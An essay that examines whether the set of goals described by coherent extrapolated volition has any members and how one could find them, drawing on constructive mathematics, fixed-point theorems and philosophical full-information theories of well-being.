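# Coherent extrapolated volition: showing that it exists and finding it

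## Proving that something exists and finding it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very capable artificial intelligence. The machine would do what people would want in common if they knew more, thought better and had reflected longer, which may differ from both what they ask for today and what its programmers think good. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He describes CEV as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together.

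Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two closed boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. Extrapolation is working out the volition from the actual person, and idealisation is the set of changes made to him in thought along the way (more knowledge, better reasoning, more time). Here only one fact has to be added, so the extrapolation is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, Fred's volition about what the code of a safe AI should look like. This Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky concedes that the Freds who emerged from different possible histories would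 probably write different AIs.

Each person has their own extrapolated volition. "Coherent" means that the machine acts only where many people's extrapolated volitions agree. In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while no amount of reflection would make them agree on pizza toppings. A machine following CEV would prevent people from being turned into paperclips but would not intervene in their choice of toppings. In the same account, Yudkowsky reserves CEV for a later, well-understood system because he considers it far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt.

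Coherent extrapolated volition specifies a process rather than a list of good things, mainly because whoever writes the list will get it wrong, and a powerful machine would make the mistake permanent. Yudkowsky pictures human motivation as a sum of hundreds of separate drives. Ten commandments would at best roughly capture ten of them, and the machine would ignore the rest. The Arbital entry gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have programmed in glorious death in battle. They could have avoided this by giving the machine a question whose answer they did not yet know. The machine must be able to compute the answer, so the word "right" is not enough by itself.

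"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) describes the kind of answer the AI should produce and whose minds it must come from, but it does not supply the method. In the paper's example, the AI takes a model of Fred's mind, adds what else it knows, does "something complicated", and produces an account of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky calls the complicated part the dynamic. He warns that the name guarantees nothing, because one could also give it to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes off the waving leaves.

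### The remark of 2013

In *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, ChrisHallquist (2013) asked readers of the forum LessWrong what had gone wrong with Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics, the study of what moral statements mean and what could make them true. One commenter, lukeprog, thought the essays relied on a strong convergence of values among people who reflect well, and that nobody had really argued for it. He listed nine works that argue for pessimism about convergence and knew of only one that argues for optimism. Another commenter, buybuydandavis, thought one could judge a person's choices by that person's own values, given unlimited information and time to think, but saw no meaning in doing this for a group whose members each have their own values. TheAncientGeek thought this view was not morality at all and amounted to "Anything Goes, or Do What Thou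 Wilt".

A commenter, now shown as anonymous, took up TheAncientGeek's phrase and answered that not anything goes, but only what we want beforehand, value while doing and approve of afterwards. The commenter described CEV as finding ways to reason and act on which all these attitudes agree, but conceded that being able to demonstrate that the set of such volitions exists "is not a construction showing how to find members of that set".

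The commenter treats the demonstration as possible but does not provide it. Elsewhere in the thread, lukeprog doubted a premise that a demonstration for all of humanity would probably need. The conversation moved on to how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and nobody responded to the concession.

Taken literally, the concession is also too weak, because a set can exist and be empty. The set of even prime numbers greater than two is empty, and the set of "goals that every human being would endorse after ideal reflection" might be too. From here on, "the set exists" means that it has at least one member, which is the claim worth proving.

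In a comment reproduced in LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that the word "coherent" specifies which parts of an extrapolated volition the machine should act on, and does not assert that the volition is coherent. The 2004 paper also requires the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's volition proves too chaotic to extrapolate. Arbital is more confident, and treats a finding that people agree on nothing as a sign that the definition of volition is silly. That may well be so, but it is only a reason to expect that a coherent volition exists under some sensible definition, which is weaker than a proof that one exists under any particular definition.

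The main problems in LessWrong's entry are that such a program would be very difficult to write and that human values may not converge. If they don't, there may be nothing to find, and even if they do, the program would still be very difficult to write.

### A proof that does not locate its object

Mathematicians have argued for more than a century over how much a proof that something exists is worth when it produces no example. The standard illustration is the theorem that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which *a* to the power *b* is rational. A rational number, such as 3/4, is a ratio of two whole numbers, while an irrational number, such as √2, can't be written that way.

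Consider √2 raised to the power √2. It is either rational or irrational.

- Suppose it is rational. Then take *a* = √2 and *b* = √2. Both are irrational, and *a* to the power *b* is rational by supposition.
- Suppose it is irrational. Then take *a* to be that very number, √2 to the power √2, and take *b* = √2. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so *a* to the power *b* is √2 to the power (√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, which is 2.

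Either way a suitable pair exists, and the theorem holds. Yet a reader who asks for the pair gets two candidates and no means of choosing between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* points out, choosing would mean deciding whether √2 to the power √2 is rational, and the proof works precisely by avoiding that decision. (Other mathematics, a good deal harder, shows that the number is irrational, so the second pair is the right one.)

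An argument of this kind is a non-constructive existence proof. Constructive mathematicians hold that to prove there is an *x* with some property, one must construct an *x* and prove that it has the property. They also require a proof of "P or Q" to include a proof of P or a proof of Q, so they can't start from "either it is rational or it is not" unless they can tell which. Hermann Weyl complained that non-constructive proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". When David Hilbert published a famous proof of this sort in 1890, his colleague Paul Gordan is supposed to have called it theology, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* recounts. Most mathematicians have since sided with Hilbert and accept such proofs, even though the proofs don't show how to find the object.

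This theorem also has a constructive proof, which is shorter. Let *a* = √2 and *b* = log₂9, the power to which 2 must be raised to get 9. Since √2 is 2 to the power ½, *a* to the power *b* is the square root of 9, which is 3. If *b* were a ratio *p*/*q* of positive whole numbers, then 2 to the power *p* would equal 9 to the power *q*, which is impossible because the first is even and the second is odd, so *b* is irrational. The mathematics blog Mathematics and Computation (2009) uses the same example to argue that people should look for constructive proofs first, because they are simpler and more concrete.

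That advice is sound where one can follow it, but how the direct proof came about seems to me more useful for CEV. The direct proof uses a different pair of numbers and a different idea from the argument by cases, and nobody derived it from that argument. So a non-constructive proof that something exists neither contains a method for finding it nor rules one out.

### Four grades of success

"Finding" covers several achievements that are easy to run together:

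1. Someone shows that the set has at least one member.
2. Someone gives a constructive procedure, a method that, followed step by step, ends with a particular member after some finite number of steps, however large.
3. The procedure is affordable with the time, computing power and information that people actually have.
4. Someone who holds a candidate can check whether it is a member, without having to trust the procedure that produced it.

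Proving that a whole number has factors other than 1 and itself can be much easier than finding them. By a theorem of Fermat's, if an odd number *n* is prime, then 2 to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *n*. For *n* = 15 the power is 16,384 and the remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime and must have such factors. The calculation does not reveal that they are 3 and 5. For a number of 600 digits, the test takes only about two thousand squarings, so a computer can quickly show that such a number has factors without finding any of them.

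We can find a number's factors by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides it exactly. If the number is the product of two primes of 300 digits each, this takes something like 10³⁰⁰ divisions, which no computer will ever perform. Faster methods exist, but much of present-day cryptography depends on their being too slow for well-chosen numbers of this size. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes only one multiplication, regardless of how they were found.

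So the grades are not strictly ordered. An answer can be easy to check even when finding it is hopeless. A procedure may also quickly return an answer whose quality nobody can judge, which is the more worrying case for an AI.

### Listing and testing

Even a non-constructive proof that a set has a member is enough to guarantee that a search will find one, provided two conditions hold. It must be possible to list the candidates so that each appears at some finite place, and there must be a test that decides in finite time whether a given candidate belongs to the set. The search tests the candidates in order and stops at the first that passes. Since the set has a member, and that member has a finite place in the list, the search must stop there or earlier.

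A proof of existence guarantees that a search that might otherwise run for ever will end. Without one, a searcher who has tested a billion candidates without success cannot tell whether there is nothing to find or the first match is further on. No general method can settle this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no algorithm can correctly report for every computable sequence of 0s and 1s whether a 1 ever occurs.

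The principle used here is known in constructive mathematics as Markov's principle. It states that if the terms of a sequence of zeros and ones cannot all be zero, then some term is one. The school around the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov accepted it because one can find that term by continuing to look. Most other constructivists are suspicious of it because it gives no bound on the search, which may not finish before the end of the universe. The two sides disagree about what counts as a construction, but they are describing the same search procedure, which is correct but may never be of use to someone who has to build something.

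The test must also be one that someone can carry out. The √2 proof leaves only two candidates, but the reader still can't tell which is right without a way to decide whether a certain number is rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sets in which the difficulty is starker. For example, a set can be defined to contain only 0 if Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is true, and only 1 if it is false. In ordinary mathematics this set has exactly one member, either 0 or 1, but nobody can name it without settling the conjecture. Constructivists call such a set non-empty but do not call it "inhabited" until someone can produce the member.

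A weaker test is also enough, one that accepts every member in finite time but may run forever on some candidates that are not members. The searcher then must not wait for any one run to finish. Instead, they run the test on the first candidate for one step, then on the first two for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on, until the test accepts a member. A test that can only reject candidates doesn't work here, because a candidate it hasn't yet rejected may still be rejected later.

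Applying this scheme to CEV requires a list of candidate goals. Any goal that a computer can act on must have a finite description, and one can list every finite text in order of length, so the list will include a description of such a goal that qualifies as CEV, if one exists. But someone has to decide how the machine should read each text as a statement of what people want, and the list would omit a volition too intricate for any finite description.

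The test has more serious problems. Nobody can write it without first defining what counts as passing. Even with a definition, deciding whether a text states what humanity would want after long reflection seems to require carrying out the reflection, or some trustworthy substitute. A roughly correct test is also unsafe in a long search, because the search will eventually find something the test wrongly accepts. Arbital describes a version of this worry about people who keep redefining CEV until the output looks right. After a dozen tries, the attempt that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

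Searching through texts would also take a lot of computation. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10²⁸⁶ texts of 200 characters, which is shorter than most paragraphs on this page. If each test involves modelling how billions of people would change their minds, even a few thousand tests might be too many. Nobody proposes to look for CEV by going through texts in order of length. Yudkowsky's dynamic is supposed to work forward from models of actual minds, much as the direct proof goes straight to log₂9. But a shortcut like that requires knowing more about the members than that they exist.

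## What it takes to belong to the set

Finding members of the set requires a definition of membership, and people have proposed at least four. The definitions differ even on what kind of thing a member is: an act, a whole system of values, a wish that an AI may carry out, or something that a wiser version of a person would want that person to pursue. A proof that members exist under one definition may therefore not hold under another.

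### Approval before, during and after

The 2013 comment amounts to a test for acts. Take all the acts open to one person, and let *B* be those she wants beforehand, *D* those she values while doing them and *R* those she approves of afterwards. The set is their intersection:

*M*₁ = *B* ∩ *D* ∩ *R*

Suppose Ana is considering five things she might do this month.

| Act | Wants it before | Values it during | Approves of it afterwards |
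|---|---|---|---|
| Take a swimming lesson | yes | yes | yes |
| Eat a second dessert | yes | yes | no |
| Have a tooth filled | yes | no | yes |
| Go to a cousin's party | no | yes | yes |
| Argue with a stranger online | yes | no | no |

Only the swimming lesson has a yes in every column, so *M*₁ has one member. Suppose Ana catches an ear infection at the pool and afterwards wishes she had stayed at home. The swimming lesson drops out of *R*, and *M*₁ is empty. Yet any two columns still overlap. The dessert is in *B* and *D*, the filling in *B* and *R*, and the party in *D* and *R*. So showing that a person's attitudes agree two at a time isn't enough to show that *M*₁ has a member.

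Most people would want a helpful machine to arrange the filling, but it fails the test unless "value" covers sitting through something unpleasant for a good reason. The test is also too lax, because it includes no idealisation. If Ana buys a worthless medicine, likes the feeling of looking after herself and never learns the truth, the purchase passes. The commenter offered the test as an account of CEV and presumably meant to add the missing knowledge, but the three attitudes don't include it. In ChrisHallquist's thread, TheAncientGeek also objected that "we" could mean each person separately or everyone together. A killing that benefits the killer might pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

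Another problem with the third column is that a person's approval can depend on what she did. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and will prefer being married if she doesn't. She will disapprove of either choice afterwards, so neither option is in *M*₁, although she has to take one of them.

### Values that survive reflection

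One can also test the values behind the acts. Let *v* stand for everything a person cares about and how she would trade one thing off against another. The reflection map *r* takes *v* and returns the values she would hold after one more round of reflection. The members are the values that another round leaves as they were, the fixed points of *r*:

*M*₂ = {*v* : *r*(*v*) = *v*}

The person must also be able to reach *v* from where she is now. A fanatic whom no argument can move also has values that survive reflection, and without this condition those values would belong to Ana's set, even though she shares none of them.

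The main difficulty is saying what *r* does. LessWrong's entry on extrapolated volition starts from what a person values now and adds the arguments that might change her mind. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, might stop after seeing a printout of his emotions that shows mostly bitterness towards the people who wear them. The entry also includes the person's own standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes her mind. A machine looking for whatever changes people's minds might find a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain, and *r* should not treat looking at it as reflection.

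The size of *M*₂ depends heavily on these choices. If a round of reflection changes nothing, every system of values is a member and the definition is useless. If reflection makes a person alternate forever between two outlooks, neither is a member. Fixed-point theorems guarantee a member only when *r* meets certain conditions, and if the order in which she hears the arguments matters, there may be no single *r* to apply them to.

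A member of *M*₂ does not settle what to do either. Ana's values might be stable and still rank two acts equally, or leave her regretting the swimming lesson because of the infection. So *M*₂ can have a member while *M*₁ has none.

### Yudkowsky's filter

Yudkowsky is concerned in 2004 with which extrapolated wishes are firm enough for a machine to act on. He introduces three quantities for judging this, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace:

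- **Spread** is unpredictability. Perhaps the most anyone can say is that you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because the rest depends on chance or on calculations nobody can carry out.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain. Bykvist's case of the reluctant spouse has the same structure.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now, and how shaky the steps to it were. At a short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

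Yudkowsky's example of medium distance is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that Fred hates Steve and made up the reason. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and would be horrified at his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is Fred's decision but not part of his volition. He would not let human helpers reason like this about their friends. He thinks they should accept a friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at such extrapolations and too fond of running other people's lives.

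Coherence, in the 2004 paper, is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle on the point in question and no strong opposition. This is different from a majority vote. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one can illustrate the idea. Score the strength *s*, spread *p* and muddle *m* of each person's wish between 0 and 1, and give the wish the weight

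*w* = *s*(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

For a proposal *x*, add up the weights of those in favour and subtract *k* times the weights of those against:

*C*(*x*) = (total *w* for *x*) − *k* × (total *w* against *x*)

Here *k* is greater than 1, because he wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create. The members are the proposals that reach some threshold *t*:

*M*₃ = {*x* : *C*(*x*) ≥ *t*(*x*)}

Suppose that in a group of a hundred people, sixty favour a proposal with strength 0.2 and muddle 0.5, so each has a weight of 0.1 and together they have 6. Ten oppose it with strength 0.9 and no muddle, for a total weight of 9, and the other thirty don't care. With *k* = 1.5 the proposal scores −7.5, and it would score −3 even if *k* were only 1.

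Yudkowsky sets a higher threshold of agreement for steering humanity into a narrow range of futures than for keeping it out of a narrow range. Commands also lose force faster than prohibitions as the extrapolation moves further from our present selves. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. So *M*₃ could include a prohibition based on an extrapolated value but leave out the matching command.

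Two features of the 2004 paper make *M*₃ less settled than the formula suggests. First, the extrapolation includes people's wishes about the extrapolation itself, so the machine must determine whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out what his desires imply. Second, before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky came to regard the rules about coherence as only features of a pleasant world to live in, because he worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. The extrapolation would then serve only to find out what humanity wants to run. On that reading, a member of the set is a design for whatever runs next, which might be a constitution or a legislative procedure that extrapolates nobody's wishes.

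In 2008 a commenter called Marcello objected that there was no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent, since your mood when you heard an argument could affect whether you came to trust it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI should act only where there is coherence. In his comment on the word "coherent", he adds that where an extrapolation has several attractors, or outlooks in which it might settle, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. That comment is about running the AI on a single extrapolated human, whereas coherence in the 2004 paper is agreement between people. A wish might therefore have to be coherent both across the ways each person might develop and across everybody.

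### The advice of a better-informed self

Philosophers developed similar definitions while asking what makes a life good for the person living it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In another of his examples, someone would love the taste of pineapple but doesn't know it. Neither person's actual desires point to what would benefit them. Somebody could tell the woman that the marriage would fail, but the other person would have to taste pineapple to find out that they love it.

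Full-information theories correct for both kinds of ignorance. In outline, the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in 1986, added a second role. His better-informed self looks at the actual person's situation and forms wishes for that person. If Ana⁺ is Ana with full, vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and with no errors of reasoning, then

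*M*₄ = {*x* : Ana⁺ would want Ana to want *x*}

The second role matters because Ana⁺'s needs differ from Ana's. Ana⁺ knows every street in every city, so she would never want a map for herself, but she would want Ana to carry one.

LessWrong lists Railton's theory among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition, and the two appeal for much the same reason. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should care about her own good if it need not be connected to what moves her. Ana⁺'s wishes are connected to what moves Ana because they develop from Ana's own. But every improvement to Ana⁺ makes her less like Ana, and at some point her advice may be no more Ana's than a stranger's.

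### Whether the adviser could exist

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To rank the lives open to Ana, the adviser must know what each would be like from the inside, and as with the pineapple, a description may not be enough. But ignorance of the others is part of some lives. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who has never known what else society offers. An adviser who remembers living in a modern city cannot experience that life as the Amish person does, but without having lived in a city, the adviser knows too little about city life. Murphy (1999) quotes the general point that the limitations a full-information theory removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

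Sobel doubts that we can solve the problem by letting the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Someone who remembers the Amish life alongside a thousand others remembers it differently from any Amish person, and it is unclear why recalling everything at once should produce one settled ranking. If her opinion changes as the memories return, someone has to decide which opinion counts. She might even see Ana's life as we would see living with a severe brain injury, and prefer that it end.

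Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the common idea that we could judge our options if we had enough information about all of them at once. What people take in depends on their character, their abilities and what they already care about. The temperament that lets someone appreciate a soldier's life may prevent her from appreciating a monk's. To appreciate both fully, the adviser would need incompatible traits at the same time. So "Ana, fully informed" may not describe a possible person, and if it does, it is unclear why that person's wishes should have authority over Ana.

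This matters for membership because *M*₄ depends on what Ana⁺ would want. If there could be no such person, nothing determines the answer. On the standard theory of "if" statements about imaginary cases, any such statement with an impossible condition counts as true. Every *x* would then be a member, including the opposite of whatever Ana needs, so the set would be as useless as an empty one.

*Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong page about Sobel's paper and its bearing on CEV, explains that most people who idealise desires think the idealised response *constitutes* the fact about what is good, so without a response there is no such fact. They therefore can't answer that Ana's good exists anyway and that the adviser was only an instrument for detecting it.

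One better reply is to require only enough information, rather than all of it. To advise Ana about her tooth, the adviser needs to know about teeth and about Ana, but doesn't need to have lived among the Amish. Yudkowsky's filter already does something similar by giving nearby selves more influence than remote ones. This reply is convincing for small decisions but less convincing for choices between whole ways of life, and most questions about humanity's long-term future involve choices between ways of life.

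A second reply is that Sobel's and Rosati's difficulties are about what one humanlike mind can hold. A machine could model many versions of Ana, each fully accustomed to one life, without merging them. That seems right, but the machine would then need a rule for combining their verdicts. The rule can't simply come from Ana⁺, because the many versions were supposed to replace her.

The most modest rule keeps only what every version recommends. If *M*₄(*j*) is the set of things that version *j* would want for Ana, the new set is the intersection of all the *M*₄(*j*). It can be empty even when every pair of versions agrees on something, as in the table of Ana's five acts. Relaxing the rule to a majority introduces the known problems of voting. Still, it is hard to imagine a sensible, well-informed Ana who would want her to leave the tooth to rot. Sobel and Rosati give strong reasons to doubt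 that one standpoint could rank every possible life. But they don't rule out that all the reasonably informed standpoints would favor some of the same things, and I think they probably would favor a few dull ones.

### An output and a coherent output

In 2012 Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, suggested a more general reason why the set might be empty. People state their values in terms of a picture of the world, which can turn out to be wrong. Somebody who has devoted her life to saving souls, for example, may come to believe that there are no souls. She then needs a principled way to translate her old value into her new picture. There may be none, because evolution put our pictures of the world together piecemeal, and Dai asked what was wrong with saying that "the solution set may just be null". His argument doesn't prove that the set is empty, and he allowed that despair might be premature.

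If "right" means whatever the extrapolation returns, an empty set would also leave the word without a meaning. LessWrong's entry equates what is right for a person at a given moment with a fixed logical constant, the result of running the extrapolation on her. We can be uncertain about this constant, as we are about a distant digit of π. But every digit of π exists, while calling the result a constant assumes that the extrapolation has one. Another critic on the forum thought that "right" should still mean something in a world where human morality fails to cohere, and concluded that the theory was mistaken.

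A long exchange on LessWrong in 2024 distinguished the claim that extrapolation would return some values from the claim that those values would be coherent, which people often confuse. One commenter had collected objections to CEV and doubted that much of human morality would remain coherent under extrapolation. A defender replied that the critic plainly had preferences already, and invited him to hand over the contents of his bank account if he thought otherwise. The defender argued that people prefer some ways of changing their minds to others, so an extrapolation that followed those preferences should return something at least as coherent as the person it started from. The critic agreed that the process would return some wants and values, but he thought the coherent part of them would probably be very small and might well be empty.

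Let *P* be everything the extrapolation returns and *c*(*P*) the part that is coherent. If the process ends with a mind that still wants things, *P* is not empty, but *c*(*P*) may be. The critic also expected that, wherever one stopped the process, further extrapolation could take the resulting person to almost any values. It is much easier for the process to end with some wants than with wants that another run would leave unchanged.

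The defender and the critic understood coherence differently. The defender thought of it as a matter of degree. If someone notices that her preferences would let a trader sell her a series of deals that guarantee a loss, she can change them and become more coherent. No physical mind can be perfectly coherent, because the usual definition requires knowing every consequence of one's beliefs. The critic found it more confusing to treat coherence as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no property.

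If the defender is right that coherence comes in degrees, whether the set is empty depends on how much coherence a member must have. Everything in *P* qualifies under the lowest standard, but nothing qualifies under a perfect one if *P* contains only the values of physical minds. An argument that the set exists is therefore incomplete without a stated standard. The two commenters could agree on every fact about human psychology and still disagree about whether the set is empty if they use different standards.

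### People without a common goal

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think that societies contain a good deal of misalignment that nobody can argue away, and hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They reject the idea that a society has some deep, perhaps hidden, objective and that all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper in connection with the difficulty of discovering what "everyone's better self would endorse". They suspect that aiming for alignment may do more harm than good, since it may inevitably mean that one group imposes its values on others.

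This is too strong as a description of CEV, because Yudkowsky's filter already allows for lasting disagreement, such as over pizza toppings. But if Leibo and colleagues are right about how much disagreement would remain, *M*₃ may contain very little, and what it does contain might be rules for living together rather than goals. People who want different things can still prefer a fair way of settling disputes to a fight. The 2004 paper similarly suggests that humanity's volition should choose a small set of background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone.

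Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing without imposing a single idealised conception of a good life. They picture several stable regions of good behaviour, each suited to a different context, whereas CEV looks for what everyone's extrapolated wishes share. They think people have some things in common, and cite surveys across several countries in which social connection matters everywhere while other ingredients of a good life vary. But they want users and communities to decide what the system should aim at, and a user may authorise it to align her immediate actions with her own higher-order goals. This is close to extrapolating one person's volition a short distance, with her consent, and it can succeed for Ana even if the set for humanity is empty.

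## One person's stable values: existence and search

Extrapolating even one person's volition requires more than her present wishes provide. Ana, for example, has never compared some of her options, would change her mind about others if she thought longer, and holds some convictions that conflict. Mathematicians and philosophers have modeled these problems and can prove that a solution exists in their models, but the proofs rest on assumptions that may not hold for Ana. The work of finding a solution ranges from almost none to more than any computer could do.

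### Filling in missing preferences

Suppose Ana would rather live in a city flat (*a*) than in a cottage (*b*), and has no view on how a houseboat (*c*) compares with either. Her preferences form a partial order. They contain no cycles, and whatever she prefers to the flat she also prefers to the cottage, but some pairs are unranked. A total order ranks every pair. Three total orders keep her preference for the flat over the cottage: *a*, *b*, *c*; *a*, *c*, *b*; and *c*, *a*, *b*.

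In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order can be extended to a total order, even over infinitely many options. So if the set consists of all complete rankings that preserve Ana's present preferences, it has at least one member unless those preferences are circular.

With finitely many options, finding a member is easy. One can repeatedly pick an option to which Ana prefers nothing else on the list, put it next in the ranking and cross it off. Such an option always exists, because otherwise one could keep moving to an option she prefers and would eventually return to an earlier one. A thousand options make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check in well under a second.

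A similar method works for an endless list of options, provided that someone can tell, for any two, whether Ana prefers one to the other. Each new option goes directly above the highest-ranked option that she likes less, or at the bottom if there is none. Any option she prefers to the new one is already ranked higher, because she also prefers it to the option just below the new one.

Szpilrajn's theorem also covers collections too large to list, such as all the points on a line. The usual proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians pick one thing from each of infinitely many collections at once without giving a rule for picking. The proof considers every partial order that preserves Ana's preferences and uses the axiom to obtain one that no further comparison can enlarge. That order must be total, since any unranked pair could be ranked without creating a circle. The general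 theorem needs some principle of this kind, and its proof gives no way to write the ranking down. This matters less for a machine, because the options a computer can handle have finite descriptions, which can be listed.

The set has too many members. Ten options that Ana has never compared can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and learning one of her preferences only halves that number. The method for finite lists returns one of these rankings, but which one depends on how the method picks when several options qualify, not on anything about Ana.

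A person may not need a complete ranking of her options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires one. These theorists require only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone could fill the gaps without creating an inconsistency. This can require more than Szpilrajn's theorem does, which guarantees a complete ranking as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee, but would rather toss a coin for coffee or cake than for tea or cake. Her preferences contain no cycle, so a complete ranking of the four options exists. But expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires that adding the same chance of cake to both sides not reverse a preference. Ana already violates this requirement, so no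 completion of her ranking can meet it.

The usual argument for complete preferences is that a trader could exploit anyone whose preferences have gaps. Say Ana owns a flat with a parking space. The trader offers her a houseboat for it, and since she ranks neither above the other, she accepts. He then offers her the same flat without the parking space in exchange for the houseboat. She accepts again, and ends up with something plainly worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, reply that Ana can avoid this without ranking the houseboat against the flat, as long as she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down.

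Some gaps in a person's preferences also seem to be part of their values. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. Someone might prefer neither without valuing them equally. If they did value them equally, adding £100 to one option would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A machine that filled this gap arbitrarily would treat one country as better and might steer people there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the same worry about systems that manipulate people into particular careers, or societies into particular structures, before anyone has formed a preference among the alternatives.

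It is also hard to know what Ana prefers now. If she buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, but her purchases fit equally well with bizarre values on which only that exact sequence of purchases is worth anything. A complete ranking may also be too hard to act on. For example, someone could value a road network by whether a short enough route visits every town, which can take impractically long to check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Camara's result that people with certain kinds of preferences can't compute fully consistent choices in any reasonable time.

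In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values. Szpilrajn's theorem adds comparisons without reasons, which is why it can assume so little about Ana. For the added comparisons to be hers, they have to come from how she would think about them.

### Repeating a round of reflection

The reflection map *r* represents one round of such thinking, and its fixed points are the values that the round leaves unchanged. A simple example represents her values as one number *x* between 0 and 1, the weight she gives to strangers' interests relative to her family's. The four maps below are made up, but each represents a way people might plausibly change their minds.

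| Map | Rule | Fixed points | What happens when Ana keeps reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | *r*(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 0.3 | 0.6 | From 0.2 she moves to 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and so on towards 0.6 |
| Reversing | *r*(*x*) = 1 − *x* | 0.5 | From 0.2 she moves to 0.8, back to 0.2, and so on for ever |
| Polarising | *r*(*x*) = *x*²(3 − 2*x*) | 0, 0.5 and 1 | From 0.4 she drifts to 0; from 0.6 she drifts to 1 |
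| Jumping | *r*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | From 0.2 she moves to 1, then 0, then 1, and so on for ever |

The settling map halves Ana's distance from 0.6 in each round. If she starts at 0.2, she is within 0.001 of it after nine rounds, although she never reaches it exactly. Stefan Banach proved the general result in 1922. It requires that the space of possible values have no missing points for the sequence to converge on, which is true of the numbers from 0 to 1. If each round of reflection also shrinks the distance between any two starting points to at most *q* times what it was, for some fixed number *q* below 1, then *r* has exactly one fixed point. Repeating *r* from any starting point approaches that fixed point, so the existence proof also gives a good procedure for finding it.

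For Ana, the condition means that whenever two versions of her who disagreed reflected, their disagreement would shrink by at least a fixed proportion. That is plausible where they disagree because each lacks some information, but much less plausible where they weigh the same facts differently. One could model two versions of her and check whether their disagreement shrinks. If it grew, the condition would fail, but no number of successful trials would prove that the condition holds for every pair.

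Under Banach's condition, Ana reaches the same endpoint wherever she starts. Some people on LessWrong were suspicious of a similar result. They worried that if trillions of moral starting points lead to a handful of endpoints, the process might determine the outcome and the person might hardly matter. But people who guess differently at a long multiplication also reach the same answer once they work it out, and nobody thinks their judgment has been overridden. Whether the endpoint is Ana's depends on whether *r* is her own way of reflecting. If *r* depends on her standards for a good argument, the endpoint can still be hers even though it doesn't depend on her present opinion.

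### Stable values that reflection does not reach

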